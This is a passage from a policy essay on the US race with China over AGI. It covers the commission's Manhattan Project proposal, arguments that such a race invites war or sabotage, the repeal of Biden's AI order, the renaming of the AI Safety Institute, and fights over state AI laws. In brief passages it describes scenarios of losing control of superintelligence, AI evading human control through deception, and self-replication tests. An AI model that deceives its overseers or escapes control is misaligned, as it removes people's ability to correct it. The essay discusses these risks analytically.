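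But the Commission also found that the United States was ahead in chips, computing power and AI models. By one estimate, Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, thought Chinese companies trailed their American peers in AI by at least two years. The Commission suggested that censorship could also hold Chinese models back, since companies had to test each one on 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that its answers were politically safe.

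None of this shows a Chinese programme to build AGI. Lovely searched the full report of almost 800 pages and found AGI mentioned only in the passages recommending that America race to build it. He also noted that the Commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These mistakes suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the draft, but the lack of evidence for a Chinese programme is the more serious problem. Lovely compared it with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

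Helberg did not respond to Lovely's request for comment. Kuiken gave Axios an argument that doesn't depend on evidence of a race. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to announce that it was further ahead than anyone had thought. By the interview, in February 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised many Americans with a strong model. An AGI programme would also take years to build, which is a reason to start before there is proof of a race.

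This is a reasonable case for preparing, through better intelligence, tighter security at the labs and perhaps spare power capacity. It is a much weaker case for publicly declaring a race. The Commission did not find a Chinese programme to build AGI, and the declaration could give Beijing a reason to start one.

### How far the comparison with the Manhattan Project holds

Kuiken defended the analogy by pointing out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme both worked through contracts with industry. DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and Union Carbide ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. But the government paid for the plants and owned them, along with the bombs, and no company would have spent about $2 billion (well over $30 billion in today's money) to build a weapon it could not sell. AGI, by contrast, has many private backers. When Kuiken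 told ChinaTalk that the Commission had been "way ahead of the curve", the host, Jordan Schneider, replied that "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism" had done the job without the government.

The wartime project also had one chain of command. General Leslie Groves could move people and materials between sites, and no other American team was competing with his. Under the Commission's plan, the government would have funded several competitors, which would have kept the race between American labs going.

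The Manhattan Project kept its secrets poorly. Soviet spies obtained key information, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The physicist Georgy Flyorov warned Stalin in 1942 after noticing that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AGI programme would be even harder to hide, because outsiders can watch its electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers. In any case, the Commission announced the goal of building AGI in a public report.

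In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, calculated that a fairly small amount of one kind of uranium would make a bomb. Nobody has made a comparable calculation for AGI. The wartime scientists still faced technical uncertainty, though. They did not know which method of producing the material would work, so they tried several at once, and in 1944 they had to abandon their first design for a plutonium bomb. A crash programme can cope with that kind of uncertainty. But the test in New Mexico in July 1945 left no doubt that the bomb worked, whereas AI developers could argue for years about whether a system met the Commission's definition.

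During the original Manhattan Project, the United States was at war with Germany, which had no nuclear weapons and no realistic way to bomb the plutonium plant at Hanford. China, by contrast, is a nuclear power and a major trading partner, and it could respond to an American AGI project in many ways short of war.

The Americans of 1942 also overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb. They had good reason to be afraid, since German scientists had discovered fission and some of the world's best physicists had stayed in Germany. But German officials concluded that year that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and in November 1944 an Allied team in Strasbourg captured papers showing that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but almost everyone else carried on, and the United States used the bomb against Japan.

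A supporter of the Commission could argue that overestimating Germany's progress toward a bomb did little harm compared with the opposite mistake. If Hitler had been close to a bomb and the Americans had not started, the result could have been a catastrophe. That justifies the decision to begin, given what people knew at the time, but not the failure to ask what the project was for once the German threat had gone. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, put the same question to today's advocates of a race in a comment that Obsolete reprinted. In Branwen's scenario, America gets AGI a year before China, which then starts a crash programme. America could try to wreck that programme with cyberattacks, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or enjoy a year of rapid growth. Branwen doubted that the advocates had chosen any of these, and the Commission had not publicly done so.

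### The "Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that a race would defeat its own purpose. They assume, as an advocate of racing must, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They ask how such governments would behave, but do not try to show that superintelligence is possible or that China wants it.

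Their main answer is that the project could lead to war. Nuclear powers deter each other because each could retaliate after an attack. A decisive advantage would have to remove that ability, so China and Russia would see an American project that was about to succeed as a threat to their existence. They might attack data centres or chip factories before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Good security would make such an attack more likely by preventing rivals from stealing the research, but without it they would keep pace and America would gain no lead from the race.

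Katzke and Futerman see three ways out, and reject each:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then America has no race to win.
- America might hide its progress, but a project of this size is too visible.
- China might expect to win, but then the race is so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

If the advocate's assumptions are right, the danger of losing control also grows. A system powerful enough to defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it. A lasting lead over other countries probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves little time to work out how to control it. Even a controllable system would give a few officials or executives enormous power at home and could make a coup much easier, and a coup would destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

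Their conclusion that both sides should hold back rests on a small game. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, the paper's table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, but the text requires the reverse.) If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

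The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would not race. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better no matter how trustworthy the other side was. Aschenbrenner, who thought an American victory could secure freedom and safety for everyone, would presumably choose a high number. Katzke and Futerman chose a low one because of the dangers they had just described, so the game adds little to their argument for a reader who doubts those dangers.

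They also give an example that weakens their own argument, at least until an agreement is in place. Suppose American leaders see a 10% risk of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China builds it if they do not. A government that regards both outcomes as equally terrible will build it.

Their first way out also looks too narrow. A government might race against a country that does not yet understand the stakes because it expects that country to understand them later. Aschenbrenner held this position, and their argument doesn't rebut it convincingly. But his position supports a quiet head start, and a public Manhattan Project would lose that advantage by alerting China to the stakes.

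The likelihood of an attack remains a matter of judgement. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered destroying China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could not hit back with nuclear weapons. Attacking the American mainland would be far more reckless than either. But the stakes would also be higher if China's leaders believed they were about to lose their nuclear deterrent for good, though they might not be sure of that until it was too late to act.

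### The sabotage objection

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a crash programme to build superintelligence would invite sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers. All three took the competition with China seriously and wanted America to make more of its own chips. But they thought a rival could respond to such a programme with steps short of open war. It could begin with spying, move on to secretly corrupting a training run, then disable power supplies or cooling systems with cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centre. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argued that it could deter any country from trying to dominate the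 others.

Covert sabotage is more plausible than an air strike. The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. A training run is a tempting target because a subtle fault could waste months of work before anyone found it.

There are good objections to relying on sabotage, however. Iran rebuilt its centrifuges after they were sabotaged, and an AI company could likewise restart from a saved copy of its model. The programme could spread its work over many sites, although Katzke and Futerman think that strict security would push it towards fewer. A rival would also have to know when the programme had become dangerous, and satellite images do not show breakthroughs in algorithms. If each side misjudges what the other will tolerate, the threat of sabotage could start the conflict it is meant to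 prevent.

Private data centres are just as visible as public ones, so cancelling the government's programme would not remove the target. But China might tolerate a company that says it is building a better assistant and feel threatened by the same computers once Washington declares that they are for reaching superintelligence first. The objection therefore counts most against the public goal of winning, and much less against government money or protection for AI companies.

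### What Congress and the White House did

Congress had not created or funded an AGI programme by the end of 2025. The closest it came was a provision in the annual defence act, signed that December, which required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. In its 2025 report, the Commission instead urged Congress to back a large initiative in quantum computing, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Another of its leading recommendations that year, on technology competition with China, is classified. When Schneider asked whether this recommendation was another Manhattan Project, Kuiken referred him to the classified annex.

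The Trump administration did not adopt the plan, but it invoked the Manhattan Project in the order of 24 November 2025 that launched the Genesis Mission. McKenzie (2025), a reporter at the American Institute of Physics, noted that officials also compared the mission's scale with that of the Apollo programme.

| | The Commission's proposal | The Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reach AGI first | Use AI to speed up science and engineering |
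| Main builders | AI, cloud and data centre companies under contract | The Energy Department and its national laboratories, with outside partners |
| Money | New multiyear funding, with no sum given | None in the order itself |
| Priority for supplies | DX rating | No DX rating |

The Genesis Mission uses AI as a tool for scientific research, whereas the Commission's goal was to build AGI. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, must build an "American Science and Security Platform" that connects government supercomputers with federal scientific data, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides overall leadership. According to Hendrix, the six priority fields are biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum science, microelectronics, critical materials and advanced manufacturing. The Department of Energy says the mission will double the productivity and impact of American science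 and engineering within a decade, though it would still have to decide how to measure them.

The analogy fits the Genesis Mission better in one respect, since the Energy Department's national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project. It fits worse on funding, because a president cannot appropriate money by executive order and the mission therefore depends on existing budgets and whatever Congress adds. Under the order's timetable, the department aimed to have a first version of the platform working on at least one scientific problem within 270 days, by 21 August 2026.

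## The repeal of the 2023 executive order and the campaign against state AI laws

The Commission wanted Congress to increase funding for AI, whereas Trump began by removing rules. He revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on his first day back in office. The order had placed only a few duties on private companies, and the AGORA database of AI policy documents, in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classifies it as applying mainly to government.

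### What the order required of developers

The reporting duties covered companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showing that they intended to. Biden's order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, models counted if they met the threshold of 10^26 operations.

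A company above the threshold had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company kept them secure;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

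Weights are the parameters of a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal weights from American labs, so the order's provisions on weights were relevant to competition with China as well as to safety.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was supposed to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

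The order did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had run none had no results to report. Companies also did not need permission to train or release a model. If a developer found that its model could help someone make a weapon, it had to report the result and describe its precautions, but it could still release the model.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. The Act allows the government to collect information from industry, and the Commerce Department has long used it to survey defence suppliers. It was reasonable to question whether that power covered continuous reports on a new commercial technology, but no court ruled on the issue before Trump revoked the order.

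The order also told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. These reports could have shown officials when a Chinese company was training a powerful model on American computers.

### What was in force, and what survived

By October 2024 the Biden White House counted more than 100 completed actions under the order, but the duties on companies were less settled. The administration announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers, and the Commerce Department ran a pilot survey that year. In September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies and estimated their combined paperwork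 at 5,000 hours a year, so reporting probably did not slow them much. The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

| Measure | Status on 20 January 2025 | After the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large models and computing clusters | Pilot survey done; permanent rule only a proposal | No presidential instruction to collect them; the Defense Production Act unchanged |
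| Reports on foreign customers training models in the cloud | Proposal only | No presidential instruction; the related cyber emergency still in effect |
| NIST guidance on generative AI and secure software | Finished in July 2024; voluntary | Still available to companies |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | In force | New versions in April 2025 |
| Advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure | At work since 2024 | Members dismissed in January 2025 |
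| AI Safety Institute | At work, with voluntary testing agreements | New name and mandate in June 2025 |

The revocation ended a reporting system that the government had only partly built. A later president could try to rebuild it, since Congress has not withdrawn the power Biden relied on.

Some of the caution in Biden's policy also survived in the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The January 2025 order gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies buy and use AI. The new versions, released in April, cut many requirements but still required agencies to test high-impact systems before using them and assess their effects.

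The treatment of the cloud rule is harder to reconcile with a policy of beating China. In a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, Trump confirmed that a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, declared in 2015, remained in effect. His own January 2021 order on checking the identity of foreign cloud customers also stayed in place. But the revocation of Biden's order ended the instruction to find out which foreigners were training large models, which an administration worried mainly about Chinese AI had good reason to keep.

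### The reasons for the repeal

Biden had justified the 2023 order by citing AI's "promise and peril". The harms he listed included fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security. He also wrote that the speed of AI progress "compels" the United States to lead, but he counted safeguards as part of leadership and promised to promote them with other countries, "including our competitors". The order's statement of purpose and its eight principles do not name China.

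In December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to repeal it. At a rally in Iowa, he linked the promise to a ban on using AI to censor Americans. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans called the order dangerous and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. They said they would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform's passage on AI did not mention China. It came out four months before the Commission proposed its AGI programme and six months before DeepSeek released the model that alarmed Washington.

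The revocation contained no argument about AI. It made general complaints about diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and told agency heads to take immediate steps to end "unlawful and radical DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion programmes). That was a reason for a general revocation of Biden's orders, which included the one on AI.

Three days later, Trump gave reasons that did concern AI. In the January 2025 order, published in the Federal Register, he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and described earlier policies as barriers to innovation. He wanted "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing (an echo of the platform), economic competitiveness and national security. The goal of dominance implies a contest, but he did not name a rival in the order.

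The complaint about ideology mostly concerned parts of Biden's order that had little to do with frontier safety. The order made equity and civil rights one of its eight principles, and critics feared that officials would push companies to slant their models' answers. They had a vivid example in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. The duties on developers, however, mainly concerned security and dangerous abilities. There was some overlap, because the order's definition of red-teaming included looking for discriminatory outputs, and future NIST guidance could have brought such tests into developers' reports. The Trump administration could have removed discriminatory outputs from the definition and kept the reports on weapons risks and the theft of model weights.

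In the written record, China was at most a minor justification for the repeal. Free speech, "ideological bias" and dislike of regulation came first and were much more explicit. Officials may also have had China in mind, which would fit their talk of dominance, but they had enough other reasons to want the order repealed.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023 to study and test advanced models. The 2023 order gave NIST related work but did not create the institute, so revoking the order did not abolish it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that gave the institute access to their new models before and after release.

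Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports his complaint that national security had long served as a cover for censorship and regulation. He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had that power, since its guidance was voluntary and it tested models only with developers' consent.

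Much of the AI Safety Institute's work continued after it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST (2025), the centre would stay within the agency and serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Lutnick wanted its evaluations to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported. These risks overlap heavily with those named in Biden's order. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name.

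The institute's mandate no longer covered safety and fairness as broadly. NIST had already removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its research agreement with the institute's outside partners. The mandate's focus on demonstrable risks also leaves less room for work on dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate, such as losing control of a system more capable than today's.

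Rivalry with other countries became part of the centre's work. Lutnick asked it to look for "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than leading American ones. Testing Chinese models is useful whatever one thinks of the race. But lobbying against foreign rules is a strange job for a testing body, because companies and governments need to trust that its results do not depend on trade policy.

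The centre's role grew again over the following year. According to NIST, the Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks, including national security evaluations and analysis of global competition. In May 2026 the centre announced further agreements with frontier developers to test models before release, though companies still took part voluntarily. NIST said the older agreements had been renegotiated to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

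The administration later renamed it a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By then the federal government had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The center's mandate therefore covers ordinary commercial systems, and it still consists of voluntary standards, voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

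The centre's independence is now in more doubt than its mandate. In October 2026 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. In November an Associated Press story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. By then the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). Closer ties to the White House could help the centre get its warnings heard, but outsiders can't check its evaluations unless it publishes them.

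### The ten-year moratorium

With the 2023 order repealed and no federal statute in its place, state laws were the remaining obstacle for opponents of AI regulation. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. It included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local laws that regulated AI models or automated decisions. States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like other technology and laws that made AI easier to deploy. The bill set no federal safety standard to replace the laws it would have blocked.

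Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill but said afterwards that she had not known it contained the ban and would have voted no if she had. The margin was so narrow that her vote alone would have defeated the bill.

Republicans were using a budget procedure that let them avoid the 60 votes normally needed in the Senate but allowed only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money. The change did not win over critics, who included seventeen Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried about the moratorium's effect on children's safety online and on her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with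 exemptions, but she abandoned it a day later because she thought the exemptions were too weak.

In the early hours of 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voting to keep it. Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed and the outcome was clear, so the result does not mean that 99 senators opposed overriding state AI laws. It is better evidence that a long ban with no federal rules behind it could not pass.

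Trump returned to the issue in November 2025, calling for a single federal standard and warning that China would otherwise easily catch up. Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill but could not get enough support, and Trump then acted without Congress.

### The order of December 2025

By this stage the race had become central to the argument. In the December order, Trump described America as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and wrote that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win it. The order names no adversary, though he had publicly named China a few weeks earlier.

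The older motives remained. Trump complained that 50 sets of state rules made compliance difficult, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulated conduct beyond their borders. He also accused states of making companies build "ideological bias" into their models. He cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to produce false results.

The attorney general had 30 days to set up the task force that would sue states, and the commerce secretary had 90 days to publish the list of onerous laws. States could lose only the broadband money left over after paying to build networks, but agencies also had to consider whether they could make other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws.

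Some of the legal theories behind this campaign are difficult to argue. Courts have long held that states may not discriminate against commerce from other states or burden it excessively. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from farms that confine pigs too tightly, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. So a state AI law is not unconstitutional just because a company changes its product nationwide to comply.

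The order also suggested that existing federal regulations might override state AI laws, but there were hardly any federal rules on AI models for state laws to conflict with. It asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider creating one in the form of a national disclosure standard. It required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to make a different argument. Congress has banned deceptive business practices, so a state that forces a company to alter a model's truthful answers might be forcing it to deceive its customers. This argument could apply to some anti-discrimination rules, but hardly to a law that requires a developer to publish its safety plans. Against laws of that kind, the order hinted at a free speech claim, that the government cannot always compel a company to disclose information.

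Lawyers at Latham & Watkins expected the order to face legal hurdles and thought its full effect was uncertain (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2025, *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*). The order exempted state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI, but only from preemption by the bill that Trump told his advisers to draft for Congress. Nothing in the order stopped the task force from suing over such laws, although the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

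### The dispute over conflicting state rules

*CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) makes a practical case for a national standard that does not depend on a race with China. Jones wrote it for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. Nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 considered AI legislation. A company that operates nationally faces different definitions, duties and enforcement standards, which raise its legal costs and make it harder to know whether a new product is lawful. Some proposals would have made developers liable for what their users do. The association also argues that a consistent national approach would help America keep its lead in AI.

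There is also a democratic argument for having Congress set the rules for a national market. Companies rarely build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state can end up setting policy for people who never voted for its legislators.

The complaint is weaker for laws on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have all passed such laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law adopts the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order and reserves most duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it poses little threat to start-ups.

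The remaining differences are often matters of degree. California gives a developer 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, while New York gives 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Complying with both laws is still a burden, particularly if the states define an incident differently, but it is much less serious than having to break one state's law to obey another's. Illinois did add a new expense by requiring an independent auditor to check whether large developers follow their own safety policies.

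The complaint about complexity applied better to Colorado's law, which covered both developers and the businesses that used their systems in areas such as mortgages, student admissions and hiring. A bank or a small software company might reasonably want one national rule for these uses. But a rule on screening job applicants seems unlikely to decide whether America or China builds AGI first. The race argument is strongest against rules that could delay frontier training, but officials used it against a much wider range of laws.

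Opponents also replied that the federal government was offering little in exchange. A single standard would reduce confusion, but the moratorium would have done so by leaving most of the field without AI-specific rules. Critics from both parties worried that this would be a favor to large AI companies, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report. People protected by state laws would have had to wait for Congress, which had not passed a general AI law.

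### What happened to the order in 2026

The executive branch missed some of its deadlines, including the 11 March 2026 deadline for the Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws. The department had still not published the list that spring, according to a May newsletter summary of Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). Without the list, the threat to broadband money had no defined targets.

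Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act on 9 April, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April. The department's request appeared to be the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Cooper, Weaver and colleagues wrote in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that it could mark the start of an effort to override state laws through litigation.

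The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's AI law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, a claim that had nothing to do with China or interstate trade. The law made companies guard against unintentional differences in outcome between groups, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. In the department's announcement, one senior official attacked "woke DEI ideology", while another warned that success in the AI race depended on removing barriers.

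Colorado replaced the law on 14 May, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but the state might well have weakened the law anyway, because Governor Jared Polis had had doubts about it since he signed it in 2024 and legislators had already postponed it once.

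Elsewhere, state legislators kept pursuing AI bills despite the order. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that they had introduced more by June 2026 than in the year before, and some of the sponsors were Republicans. The Illinois audit bill passed almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying "we're pretty independent".

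On 1 July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on the policy statement that Trump had ordered. In the draft, the agency argued that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law". By late November no court had ruled on the FTC's argument.

Congress remained the surer route to overriding state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House sent it a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that came closer to a compromise. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development.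 Important members of both parties criticised it harshly.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would let them regulate the businesses and people who use AI and protect children. Transparency, audits and incident reporting are central to the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the bill could still greatly affect safety.

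Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after a campaign in which AI was a newly prominent issue, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). On 19 November Trahan proposed that the bill set only a minimum, so that states could keep laws that protected people more than the federal one and only weaker laws would be preempted. That would answer many of the objections to preemption, but companies would still face different rules in different states, and someone would have to decide which laws count as more protective.

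## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the goal of global dominance

After repealing Biden's order, the new administration had a goal, "global AI dominance", but no programme for reaching it. In the January 2025 order, Trump told his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser to write one. The order (Federal Register, 2025) defines "artificial intelligence" but not "dominance", so the three officials also had to decide what dominance meant.

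### How the plan came about

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Its notice, the Federal Register's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), suggested about twenty topics, from chips and energy to safety standards. In it, officials accused Biden of hampering innovation with burdensome requirements, but they did not mention China. Elsewhere, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), they had made it clear that beating China was a major priority.

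Vice President JD Vance presented the new approach to an international audience on 11 February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. The law firm Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) summarises his four priorities: American AI should be the global "gold standard", governments should avoid excessive regulation, AI should be free of ideological bias, and workers should benefit from its growth. Vance also conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window", as quoted in Hodges's *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025).

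Vance's main target was European regulation, which he feared could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off", as the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) records. He addressed China less directly, accusing "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to censor speech and spy on users, and promising to block them (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). More than 60 countries, including China, signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

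By the deadline of 15 March, OSTP had received 8,755 comments, according to Mintz (2025).

### What companies and critics asked for

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, used China to support nearly every request. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and that the latest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how narrow the American lead had become. He wanted companies that joined a voluntary testing scheme to be exempt from state laws on frontier model security, partly because such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He also wanted the government to defend developers' right to train on copyrighted works. If Chinese developers had unlimited data and Americans did not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". His other requests included priority ratings for gas turbines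 and transformers, similar to the rating the Commission had wanted for its AGI programme, and exemptions from environmental review.

Google wanted many of the same things but said less about China. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, access to copyrighted material for training, and more electricity. It mentioned "a global AI competition", but it named China in a much narrower warning that foreign companies could use wrongly granted American patents to obstruct their rivals. Google also opposed Biden's "diffusion rule", which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, arguing that it put too heavy a burden on American cloud companies.

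Anthropic (2025) expected "powerful AI", with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up its own ability to test models for national security risks. It thought developers should have to run such tests if there was evidence of critical risks. Anthropic also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, better security at the labs, and tighter controls on chips, including the H20, which Nvidia had designed for sale to China. Its submission also mentioned DeepSeek, but mainly as a reason for testing, because DeepSeek's model had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons.

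A Just Security comparison of submissions shows that other groups drew different lessons from China. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, thought export controls were hurting American companies without slowing China much. The Center for a New American Security, which works on defence policy, proposed releasing versions of Chinese open models with the censorship removed. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) supported American open models, partly to compete with Chinese ones. CDT also wanted independent oversight of AI in national security agencies, and CSET wanted protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

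Nearly everyone could agree that China was a serious competitor and still disagree about what to do. Officials could cite DeepSeek's success as a reason for lighter rules, more testing, tighter export controls or looser ones.

| Request in March 2025 | Who made it | Result in the July plan |
|---|---|---|
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Not included; less federal money for states with burdensome rules |
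| Protection for training on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google | Not included |
| Exemptions from environmental review | OpenAI | Included for some data centre work |
| Use of federal land for data centres | Anthropic | Included |
| National security tests of frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Included, in partnership with developers |
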